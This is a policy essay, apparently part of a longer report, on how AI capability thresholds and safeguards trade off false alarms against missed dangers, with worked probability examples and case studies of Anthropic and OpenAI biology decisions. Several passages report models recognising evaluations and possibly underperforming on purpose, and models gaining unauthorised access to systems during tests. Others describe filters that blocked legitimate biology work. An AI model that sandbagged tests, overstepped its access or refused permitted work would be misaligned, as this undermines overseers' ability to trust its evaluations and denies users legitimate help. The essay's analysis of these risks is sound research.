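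Some small models score nearly as well as much larger ones. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in August that Qwen 3.8 27B, a Chinese model with 27 billion parameters, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point behind two models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Parameter counts can exaggerate the difference in training compute, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. Still, the rule of thumb suggests that a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 62 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and ten times that to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. If its developer used 40 trillion tokens, the model would fall below every general limit in the table, while less capable models that used more compute would be above them.

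Lowering the compute limits would catch more of the efficient models, but it would also catch many models that pose no unusual danger. Raising them would do the opposite. The Commission can change the EU's limit as algorithms and hardware improve, and California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year from 2027. Revision can correct a limit that is wrong for most models, but no single compute limit can separate an efficient dangerous model from an inefficient harmless one. Toh and Jain reach a similar conclusion and would use compute to set a minimum tier for a model, never a maximum.

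Compute used after the main training run creates another difficulty. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from this later stage. SB 53 counts some of this compute towards its limit, because it goes to further training such as reinforcement learning. The limit excludes the rest, which a model uses after training to work through intermediate steps before giving an answer.

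These changes have had a large effect on overall scores. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points per year, compared with 6 points per year for models without such reasoning. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the software tasks that models could complete in METR's tests. By that conversion, models could complete tasks about seven times as long after a year at the faster rate, but only a little over twice as long at the slower rate.

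Users can add still more computing power after release. A customer with enough money could run dozens of copies of a model together, as OpenAI's experts did with Astra, without changing its training compute. A composite index works somewhat better here because evaluators can rerun the tests with more time and better tools, but the score still depends on how much computing power they allow.

### One danger, measured by overall progress

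A policy can use a measure of overall capability to judge whether a single-capability trigger has been met. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research covers one domain, but a company can cross it when its general rate of progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic can therefore check whether its models are improving unusually fast, as METR did with Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, instead of finding one test that represents all of AI research.

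An overall measure fits the risk of AI taking over AI research, because models should then improve at many things at once, and an index that averages many things should show it. But a model could become capable of helping someone make biological weapons with hardly any change in its average, so the index could miss that risk.

A jump in the measure still wouldn't show by itself that automation was the cause. The arrival of reasoning models more than doubled the yearly gain on Epoch's index at a time when AI could do much less of a researcher's job than it can now. To attribute a jump to automation, a company would need other evidence, such as records of who did the research and how much computing power it took.

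Outsiders also need to know what is in the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a set of online notes by hugobowne, Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones. Anthropic has good reason to add its own tests, since public benchmarks stop being informative once the best models approach full marks. But outsiders cannot use Epoch's scores to check whether Anthropic's progress has doubled by its own measure. A law that used this trigger would have to require either a shared set of tests or the kind of inside access that Anthropic gave METR.

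## How should false alarms be weighed against missed dangers?

Any policy, whether it relies on one test, several tests or an overall index, will sometimes restrict a harmless model and sometimes clear a dangerous one. A stricter rule usually makes missed dangers rarer and false alarms more common. Anyone who can roughly estimate how bad each error is, and how likely the model is to be dangerous, can work out whether to favor a stricter or looser rule.

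Policies should lean heavily towards caution for most safeguards, because unnecessary filters and monitoring do far less harm than a catastrophe. Halting development unnecessarily does much more harm than adding those safeguards, and weak evidence seldom justifies a halt unless the possible danger is enormous.

### When to act

Suppose a company is deciding whether to apply safeguards to a model, and p is the probability that the model is dangerous, given all the evidence so far. C<sub>fa</sub> is the cost of a false alarm and C<sub>md</sub> is the cost of a missed danger. If the company applies the safeguards, it makes a mistake only if the model is safe, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × C<sub>fa</sub>. If it doesn't apply them, the expected cost is p × C<sub>md</sub>. The company should therefore act when

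p > C<sub>fa</sub> / (C<sub>fa</sub> + C<sub>md</sub>)

If a missed danger and a false alarm are equally harmful, safety obligations should apply once the probability of danger reaches 50%. If a missed danger is 50 times as harmful, they should apply at 1/51, or about 2%, and a company that waited until danger was more likely than not would act far too late.

Other fields use the same rule. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to decide which computer security alerts staff should investigate. In the classic medical version, explained in *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1 / (1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't.

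In the medical version, a treatment that doesn't work is pointless, however deadly the disease. Likewise, C<sub>md</sub>, the cost of a missed danger, is only the harm that the safeguards would have prevented, minus the cost of those safeguards. It should also allow for the chance that nobody ever misuses the model. The estimate can include other outside factors, such as who the attackers are. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that capability thresholds often neglect such factors.

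In a simpler form of the rule, acting is justified when the probability of a problem exceeds the cost of acting as a share of the loss that acting would prevent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses this form to decide when an answer needs review before release. A 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not one that costs 40%.

### A model that passes its test and still needs safeguards

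Suppose evaluators think, before any testing, that there is a 10% chance that a new model could help novices make a biological weapon. Their test misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A missed danger costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values for a real frontier model. Among 1,000 models like this one, the results would on average be:

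| | Test flags it | Test clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Of the 830 models that the test clears, 20 are dangerous. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 2.4% (20/830). That is still above the 2% cut-off, so the company should apply the safeguards anyway. A positive result raises the chance to 47%, which is far above the cut-off, although a flagged model is still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous.

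The company would do better to ignore this test and safeguard all 1,000 models than to treat a pass as clearance. If a false alarm costs 1 unit, safeguarding every model costs 900 units, one for each safe model. Following the test costs 1,090 units, 90 for false alarms and 1,000 for the 20 missed dangers.

Developers who activate safeguards as a precaution accept some false alarms to reduce the risk of missing a danger. In 2025, Anthropic required stricter protections for any model that it had not shown to be "sufficiently far below" a threshold. It applied them to Claude Opus 4 without determining that the model needed them. The drawbacks it named were modest: moderate extra computing and some blocked requests from legitimate users. OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

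However, "we cannot rule it out" is a poor way to state the rule, because no test rules anything out completely. A company might say this about a 3% or a 0.01% chance of danger, but under a 2% cut-off only the 3% chance would justify safeguards. MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*, a medical reference, warns that doctors and patients may misinterpret phrases like "cannot exclude" and recommends using numbers where they are available. An AI developer that relies on such a phrase should give at least a rough probability with it.

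### When a negative result is enough

A negative result can clear a model if the model was unlikely to be dangerous to begin with or if the test rarely misses dangerous models. The table shows the chance that a model is dangerous despite a negative result, for tests that wrongly flag 10% of safe models.

| Chance of danger before the test | Test misses 5% | Test misses 20% | Test misses 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
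| 2% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 8.7% | 19.2% |

If a model had a 30% chance of being dangerous before testing, a pass on even the best of these tests wouldn't bring that chance below a 2% cut-off. A developer may face this situation if its last model came close to a threshold and its next one is much more capable.

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, distinguished whether to test from whether to treat. A doctor should do neither if disease is very unlikely, and should treat without testing if it is likely enough. Testing is useful only between those two thresholds. For the AI test that misses 20%, ignoring the cost of testing, that range is a 0.25% to 8.3% chance of danger. Below that range, even a positive result wouldn't justify safeguards, and above it, even a negative result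 wouldn't remove the need for them. If the chance is 10%, a company should start on the safeguards and look for a better test.

A single miss rate is also a simplification, because tests are more likely to miss a model that has barely crossed a threshold than one far beyond it. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) estimates a model's danger as the highest level that any test detects, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance of missing a crossing is e<sup>−kd</sup>, where k is the sensitivity and d is how far the model has passed the threshold. If k is 1, the tests miss 90% of models that are 0.1 units past the threshold, 37% of those 1 unit past it and 14% of those 2 units past it. A negative result is therefore better evidence that a model is not far past the threshold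 than that it has not crossed the threshold at all.

Evaluators can measure how often a test misses a dangerous ability by running the test on a reference model that they know has it. Kaur (2026) finds in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that AI companies routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the ability in them. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much to trust a negative result. Even with it, they may trust the result too much if the new model recognises that it is being tested and the reference model did not.

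Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, also calculates how large a test has to be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and a safe one to 0.5%, the regulator needs 915 prompts with no harmful answers to justify release. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the regulator needs about 92,000. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts.

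An expert campaign is an alternative to a larger test. If the campaign flags 90% of dangerous models and only 10% of safe ones, a negative result would reduce the chance of danger in the earlier example from 10% to 1.2%, low enough to clear the model. Kaur points out that a campaign must also avoid flagging safe models. One that flags 90% of dangerous models but also 85% of safe ones provides very little evidence of safety when it flags nothing, and five such results provide less evidence than one from the better campaign.

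### Combining tests

A policy with four single-capability triggers gives a safe model four chances to set off a false alarm. If each test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and the errors are independent, a model that is safe in all four domains has about a 34% chance of triggering at least one obligation (1 − 0.9<sup>4</sup>).

The overall false alarm rate is less serious than it sounds, because a false alarm in biology may require only biology safeguards. It would be a serious problem if any alarm led to a halt. To keep the overall rate at 10%, each test could wrongly flag only 2.6% of safe models, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would probably miss more of the dangerous ones.

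Requiring two tests to agree has the opposite effect. Suppose two independent tests for the same danger each miss 20% of dangerous models and flag 10% of safe ones. The last column of the table uses the same 10% starting chance and the same costs as before.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed | Safe models flagged | Cost per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 1,090 |
| Either of two tests | 4% | 19% | 371 |
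| Both of two tests | 36% | 1% | 1,809 |
| At least two of four tests | 2.7% | 5.2% | 183 |

Requiring both tests nearly eliminates false alarms, but it is the most harmful rule overall because it misses more than a third of dangerous models. It would be better than the "either" rule only if a missed danger were less than about five times as bad as a false alarm.

A company that runs four tests can require agreement between tests and still reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) studies a similar choice for military coalitions, whose members vote on whether to retaliate after an apparent attack. A voting rule that makes retaliation easier also makes the coalition more likely to respond to an accident or blame the wrong country.

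Suppose a combined trigger requires two different abilities, such as hacking and autonomy. If each test catches 80% of the models that have the ability it tests for, the trigger will catch only 64% of the models that have both, so the 36% miss rate applies here too. But failing to flag a model that is good at hacking and has no autonomy is easier to justify, because that model may not pose the danger at all. The hacking test alone would flag such a model 80% of the time, while the combined trigger would flag it only 8% of the time, because the autonomy test would also have to flag it by mistake.

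All these figures hold only if the tests make independent mistakes, which is unlikely. Bengio and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently in them. A model that underperforms on one test for this reason will probably underperform on the next.

Suppose that 10% of dangerous models do this on every test, and that the remaining misses are independent between tests. Each test still misses 20% of dangerous models, but the "either" rule now misses 11% instead of 4%. The "both" rule misses 29% instead of 36%, because more of the misses fall on the same models. If the two tests always made the same mistakes, the two rules would perform like a single test. Shared causes of false alarms would likewise bring the 34% false alarm rate for four triggers down towards 10%, and raise the 1% rate for the "both" rule towards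 10%.

Correlation also weakens the evidence from a single large test. In Kaur's example, prompts come in groups of 25 variations on a theme, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. A benchmark of 520 such prompts provides only about as much evidence as 153 independent ones.

A second test is therefore most useful when it can fail for different reasons from the first. For example, a laboratory study with volunteers could follow a set of written questions. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends combining evidence using a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of each event depends on others. Evaluators must then specify how far their tests overlap, though they may have little data to go on.

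### Cheap obligations and expensive ones

A model has no single cut-off, because obligations differ in cost and in how much harm they prevent. In the table, we assume that a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage on average if nobody did anything. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Obligation | Cost | Damage it would prevent if the model is dangerous | Act when the chance of danger exceeds |
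|---|---|---|---|
| Report to a regulator | $100,000 | $100 million | 0.1% |
| Further tests | $5 million | $500 million | 1% |
| Filters and monitoring | $100 million | $5 billion | 2% |
| Halt, with filters already in place | $3 billion | A further $4 billion | 75% |

A company that thinks there is a 2.4% chance of danger should report the model, keep testing and apply the filters, but it should not halt. Even cheap obligations must be useful. Further tests, for example, would waste $5 million if no result could change what the company did next.

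The cut-off for halting is high here partly because the filters would already prevent half the damage. If the company had no filters ready, a halt might prevent $9 billion of damage, and the cut-off would fall to 33%. The 47% chance after a positive test would then justify halting, but only until the filters were ready. This supports temporary halts like the one in OpenAI's rule for Critical models.

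The size of the possible harm matters just as much. If a dangerous model caused $100 billion of damage instead of $10 billion, every cut-off in the table would fall to a tenth of its value, and a 7.5% chance of danger would justify a halt even with the filters in place.

Other industries also attach different duties to different levels of risk. According to Koessler and colleagues, the UK nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between two such limits, operators must usually keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. AI policies can similarly use tiers of obligations.

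### Who pays for each error

The calculation doesn't account for who bears the losses from each kind of error. In a false alarm, the developer loses computing power (such as the 20% overhead of OpenAI's monitoring), staff time and sales. The harm from a missed danger falls mostly on the public. If a developer expected to bear only a tenth of that harm, its ratio would fall from 50 to 5, and its cut-off would rise from 2% to 17%. It could reason correctly from its own losses and still expose everyone else to far too much risk.

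That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the cut-off. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives to do so, because the possible harm falls on people outside the company.

False alarms also harm the public. Overcautious filters can delay a vaccine researcher's work or stop a security team from proving that a flaw is real. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that thresholds for requiring outside audits should leave room for beneficial innovation. A regulator who expects blame for disasters but not for lost benefits may set the threshold too low.

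There is also no agreed way to measure the harm from either error. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit would justify the risk of one death, and used airlines' revenue to estimate that benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery never appears in a company's revenue. Even in established industries, the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

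Some regulators also treat one large accident as worse than many small ones with the same total number of deaths. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. Applying this approach to AI would lower the cut-off for catastrophic harms still further.

People don't have to agree on an exact ratio, however. In the worked example, safeguards are justified after a negative test if a missed danger is more than about 40 times as bad as a false alarm, so someone who puts the ratio at 100 and someone who puts it at 10,000 can support the same decision. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which applies the same rule to the allocation of donated kidneys, tests seven ratios from 0.1 to 9. AI developers could also publish a range of ratios and show where their decision would change.

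### Guesses that favour release

The starting probability is harder to defend than the costs. With so few past incidents, a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous may be little more than one group's opinion. In the worked example, lowering that guess to 8% would bring the chance of danger after a negative test down to 1.9%, just under the cut-off. Keeping the 10% but claiming that the test misses 16% of dangerous models instead of 20% would have the same effect, and nobody could prove either change wrong.

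This makes the formula a poor automatic rule for borderline cases. It still works well when every reasonable guess gives the same answer, and it helps people find which number they disagree about. Raman and colleagues recommend margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. But a 2% cut-off already reflects a strong preference for avoiding missed dangers, so an extra margin could count the same worry twice. A margin makes more sense for something the calculation leaves out, such as better tools that users may connect to the model after release.

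A bigger problem is that the people making these guesses often work for the company that a false alarm would hurt. They choose the tests, decide how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability, and estimate how much a negative result means. They can often get the result they want without lying, by stopping the search a little early. Competition makes this worse. Bova and colleagues identify it as one of the main reasons testing might fail, because companies in a race may not develop good tests or may not act on what the tests find.

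Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the question among outside assessors, so that no single assessor controls the final answer. One might estimate how much a model helps an attacker to acquire a pathogen, and another how much it helps with producing or releasing it. Kaur recommends that companies publish their decision criteria before the results come in. Kaur also recommends that independent bodies keep some test questions private and check whether the tests are good enough to support companies' claims. If a company had already published its cut-off and starting probability, it would be much harder for it to change that starting probability from 10% to 8% after seeing a negative result.

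## What mistakes have capability thresholds made so far?

The record so far can't show whether false alarms or missed dangers are more common, which makes it harder for developers to weigh one against the other with confidence. Safety filters have clearly blocked a good deal of harmless work, and the first model to get Anthropic's stricter biology protections may not have needed them. Nobody has publicly confirmed that a biology threshold missed a dangerous model, but that is weak reassurance because such a miss might come to light only after an attack.

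Safeguards make it hard to check afterwards whether a threshold was right. If a company protects a model and no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the model was harmless or the protections worked. Even without protections, a year without an attack is only weak evidence that a model is harmless. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would have a 2% chance of leading to an attack each year. After one year without an attack, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to 9.8%.

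### Did Claude Opus 4 need its protections?

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Claude Opus 4, released that May, as the company's first deployment under its ASL-3 standard. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need these protections but that a near-future model might. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said that in internal tests Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on making biological weapons. Anthropic couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it applied the protections as a precaution.

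Anthropic said the new filters targeted long chains of help towards a weapon and were not meant to block single facts that anyone could look up. The company also put more than 100 security controls in place. These included requiring two people to approve access to the model's weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them, which makes it harder to steal a very large file before somebody notices. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It later said the burden on its operations had been reasonable.

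OpenAI made a similar choice when it treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. In September 2026, it was still using this approach in biology, treating Astra as High "precautionarily" and saying that laboratory studies might eventually change that conclusion. Anthropic has become more definite. That same month, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, which is what its lower biology threshold, CB-1, describes. If Anthropic is right about Mythos 5.1, its 2025 protections may have come too early, but it would have needed them eventually.

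### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on these decisions. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models included Opus 4 from the start and GPT-5 from the day of its release, six weeks in. The researchers switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the results reflect what the models could do without them.

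The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. They got no instructions for the procedures and had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

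The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main measure, but two more successes would have put it ahead. It did better at growing cells, though that difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. This was one significant result among several comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

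Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. The AI group finished the cell task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they designed after seeing the data, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large help.

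The models were worst at the DNA task, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the other group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how healthy cells look, or how to keep a sample sterile, from a video than from text.

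### Does the trial show a false alarm?

It makes a false alarm more likely, but the trial was too small to confirm one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and far fewer people succeeded in either group. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and they would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time.

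The threshold is also too vague for the trial to show whether a model has crossed it. CB-1 depends on whether a model can "meaningfully help" and gives no number. An improvement of 1.4 times might count as meaningful if millions of people have access to the model, or might not if almost all of them would still fail. Hong and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on how much help to a novice is enough to matter.

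The trial also differed from a real attack. The participants' work was easier in some ways, because they had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials or join the separate tasks into one project. But they could use the AI models only during sessions, about 156 hours in total, and the researchers barred them from studying the techniques at home. An attacker with six months and a strong motive could practise for much longer.

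Anthropic also made its decision before the trial began, and the results weren't published until February 2026. A precaution can be right at the time even if the danger turns out not to exist. Under the decision rule for low-burden safeguards, wrongly leaving protections off does much more harm than wrongly applying them, so Anthropic would have needed much stronger evidence of safety to leave them off.

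### Why the result doesn't carry over to newer models

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Their participants weren't especially good at using AI. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. People may get better with practice, and newer biology tools make fewer errors in analysing sequences, where the models in the trial had the most trouble.

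The larger problem is that the more informative tests take too long. Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials are more informative, but by the time researchers finish one, more powerful models are available. Hong and colleagues published their results almost eight months after their trial's first session. If a trial on the same schedule had started the day Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, its results would arrive around July 2027.

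Waiting for laboratory proof would therefore leave each new model without safeguards during the months when it is most widely used. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a novice, and developers should account for that when interpreting scores. But it does little to show that a model released more than a year later is harmless.

### How often filters block legitimate work

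Unnecessary blocking is the best-documented problem with the biology thresholds. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some risky topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledges that the company tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

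That figure includes correct and mistaken blocks across cybersecurity and biology, so the safeguards can't have interrupted harmless work in more than 5% of sessions overall. But the average includes people who never ask about biology, so biologists probably ran into the filters far more often. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions sent to the weaker model "sometimes comically" broad.

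*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. Anthropic kept the blocks on work such as virology and toxicology, which has both peaceful and military uses. If Anthropic was right that the requests it now allows are harmless, at least about 85% of its earlier biology blocks were unnecessary.

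Any filter for a very rare danger will produce mostly false blocks, so this is less damning than it sounds. Suppose 10 out of 100,000 biology sessions involve someone who wants a weapon. A filter that catches 9 of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest will block about 1,000 harmless sessions, so 99% of its blocks will be mistakes. The filter might still be worth having. The share of *legitimate* requests that a filter blocks is a better measure of the burden, but no developer appears to have published that figure for biology.

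A bad filter doesn't prove that the threshold was wrong. Fable 5 could have had both the ability to help a novice make a weapon and a filter that blocked ordinary questions about cells. In that case the company should fix the filter and keep the rating, which is roughly what Anthropic did. The same applies to Astra, whose cyber safeguards frustrated legitimate defenders although its Critical rating looks correct. A mistaken block also does much less harm if the researcher gets an answer from a slightly weaker model instead of no answer.

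### How tests might miss a danger

Evaluators may fail to draw out what a model can do. In a test of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 a budget of one million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the public price. The human participants spent two to three hours on the task, and a few hours of a specialist's time costs several times that much. Models often do better on hard problems when they can work for longer, so a larger budget might have raised the score.

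Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do. OpenAI compares its models' scores on biology tests with baselines based on experts' performance. It reports each score twice, the second time counting every refusal as correct.

| Test | Expert mark | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
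| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |

On the test of practical knowledge, the result depends on how refusals are counted. Astra's scores are equivalent to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals on 60 questions. It would have reached the experts' 80% if it knew the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it refused. OpenAI assumes that it knew all 16, which reduces the chance of missing a danger but raises the chance of a false alarm.

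Old tests can also become saturated, meaning that models score too near the top for the test to distinguish between them. Astra passed a fourth test as well, but OpenAI thinks two of the four may be saturated. At the Critical level, OpenAI is replacing two of its three biology tests with three new ones. Astra scored below the mark on all of the resulting four tests, but the three new ones have no track record with earlier models.

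A model can also become more useful after testing. Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to its safety report to cover "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. An agent that runs continuously might complete a project that the same model would not finish in a short test. OpenAI updated its report, but outsiders who build their own tools around a model don't have to tell anyone.

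Dangers that a policy doesn't track are the hardest to count, because there is no threshold for a model to cross. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, and its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. Anthropic then raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after such incidents. The incidents were not catastrophic, but this is the closest any of the three companies has come to saying that its earlier view was too optimistic.

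A threshold can also work as intended and still leave people unprotected if somebody forgets to turn on the safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, or about 400,000 exchanges a day. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, but this was a much larger gap than a flaw in one test question. A company therefore can't count a model as protected just because its policy requires safeguards.

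### When a model knows it is being tested

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour during tests less reassuring. In Apollo Research's pre-release tests of Astra, the model expressed awareness that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting Apollo reported, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

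Astra rarely misbehaved in these tests, but Apollo had only three days and thought the low rates were not substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment. The percentages count only awareness that the model expressed in its reasoning, so the model could have been aware more often. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise lists this as one limit of its argument about misalignment, since such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

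Apollo's figures come from tests of behaviour, such as whether a model would falsify data, not tests of capability. Nearly any model could tell that a multiple-choice question about virology is part of a test, but this does no harm if the model still answers as well as it can. The danger is that a model might recognise a capability test and deliberately underperform. Nobody has shown that this caused a company to miss a threshold, and Apollo's percentages don't estimate how often it happens.

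### How Anthropic decided about Mythos 5.2

A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's higher biology threshold, if it can in effect replace the rare experts whose skill currently limits the development of novel weapons. Since June 2026, Anthropic has decided several times, without a conclusive test, that a new model fell short of this threshold. It called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", having relied heavily on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten.

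In November, Anthropic had people work with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on stand-in projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. The results, which Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, were mixed.

- Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the work, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5.
- Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have finished in the time without the model.
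- No project plan scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was, and cited research that was only loosely relevant.

Sixteen hours is two working days, so the model appears to have saved people about 13 days of work, twice as much as Opus 5.5 did if its users had the same amount of time. Progress was rapid by that measure, but Anthropic seems to have put more weight on feasibility and judgment. That makes sense for a threshold about replacing rare experts, because a team that works seven times as fast can still produce an unworkable plan.

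Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed CB-2, but he complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what result would have changed the decision. If a feasibility score of 3 is safe, Anthropic could say whether a 5 or a 7 would also be safe. Without a stated cutoff, the company can decide each time that a modest improvement isn't quite enough to cross the threshold.

He also doubted that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. That seems right, because the exercise measures how people do with the model using the tools and techniques they have now. The model's main weakness is poor judgment about which ideas are new and which details matter. After release, someone might find a way around that weakness, perhaps by pairing the model with a good expert or with software that checks its claims. People could then do much more with the same model.

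A wrong decision about Mythos 5.2 would still leave it with some protection, since Anthropic already applies the safeguards for known weapons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the public version, Fable, has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. This arrangement is well suited to stopping novices but less suited to stopping the attackers CB-2 covers, because a well-funded team of trained scientists would find it easier than a novice to pass as a legitimate laboratory.

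### Which error is more common?

One recent case supports the worry about trained scientists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026) adds that the company had strengthened safeguards in its latest models against biological research that could also be used to make weapons.

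This is some of the best public evidence that the biology safeguards address a real threat, but it can't show that a threshold prevented an attack. Much of the research that could help someone make a weapon could also help them make a vaccine. Because Anthropic stopped the work, nobody will find out what the scientists would have done, or whether the model's help would have made a difference.

Mistaken blocks easily outnumber known missed dangers, but the counts aren't comparable because a mistaken block wastes a few minutes of someone's day, while a missed danger could kill thousands of people. It is fairer to compare the models that a company protected unnecessarily with the models that it should have protected but didn't. In biology, Opus 4 and other models from the same period may have been protected unnecessarily, and no model is confirmed to have lacked protection it needed. There are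 too few cases, and the evidence about each is too uncertain, to conclude that thresholds have been too strict or too loose.

Companies have reason to be careful about how they learn from mistakes. Customers complain every day when safeguards block harmless requests, so a company finds out about these errors quickly and has a commercial reason to fix them, as Anthropic did within two months of releasing Fable 5. But nobody complains about a missed danger in biology until someone acts on it. A company that corrects only the errors it can see will tend to loosen its safeguards over time, whether or not they were too strict to begin with.

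## How can a policy combine narrow triggers with a wider assessment?

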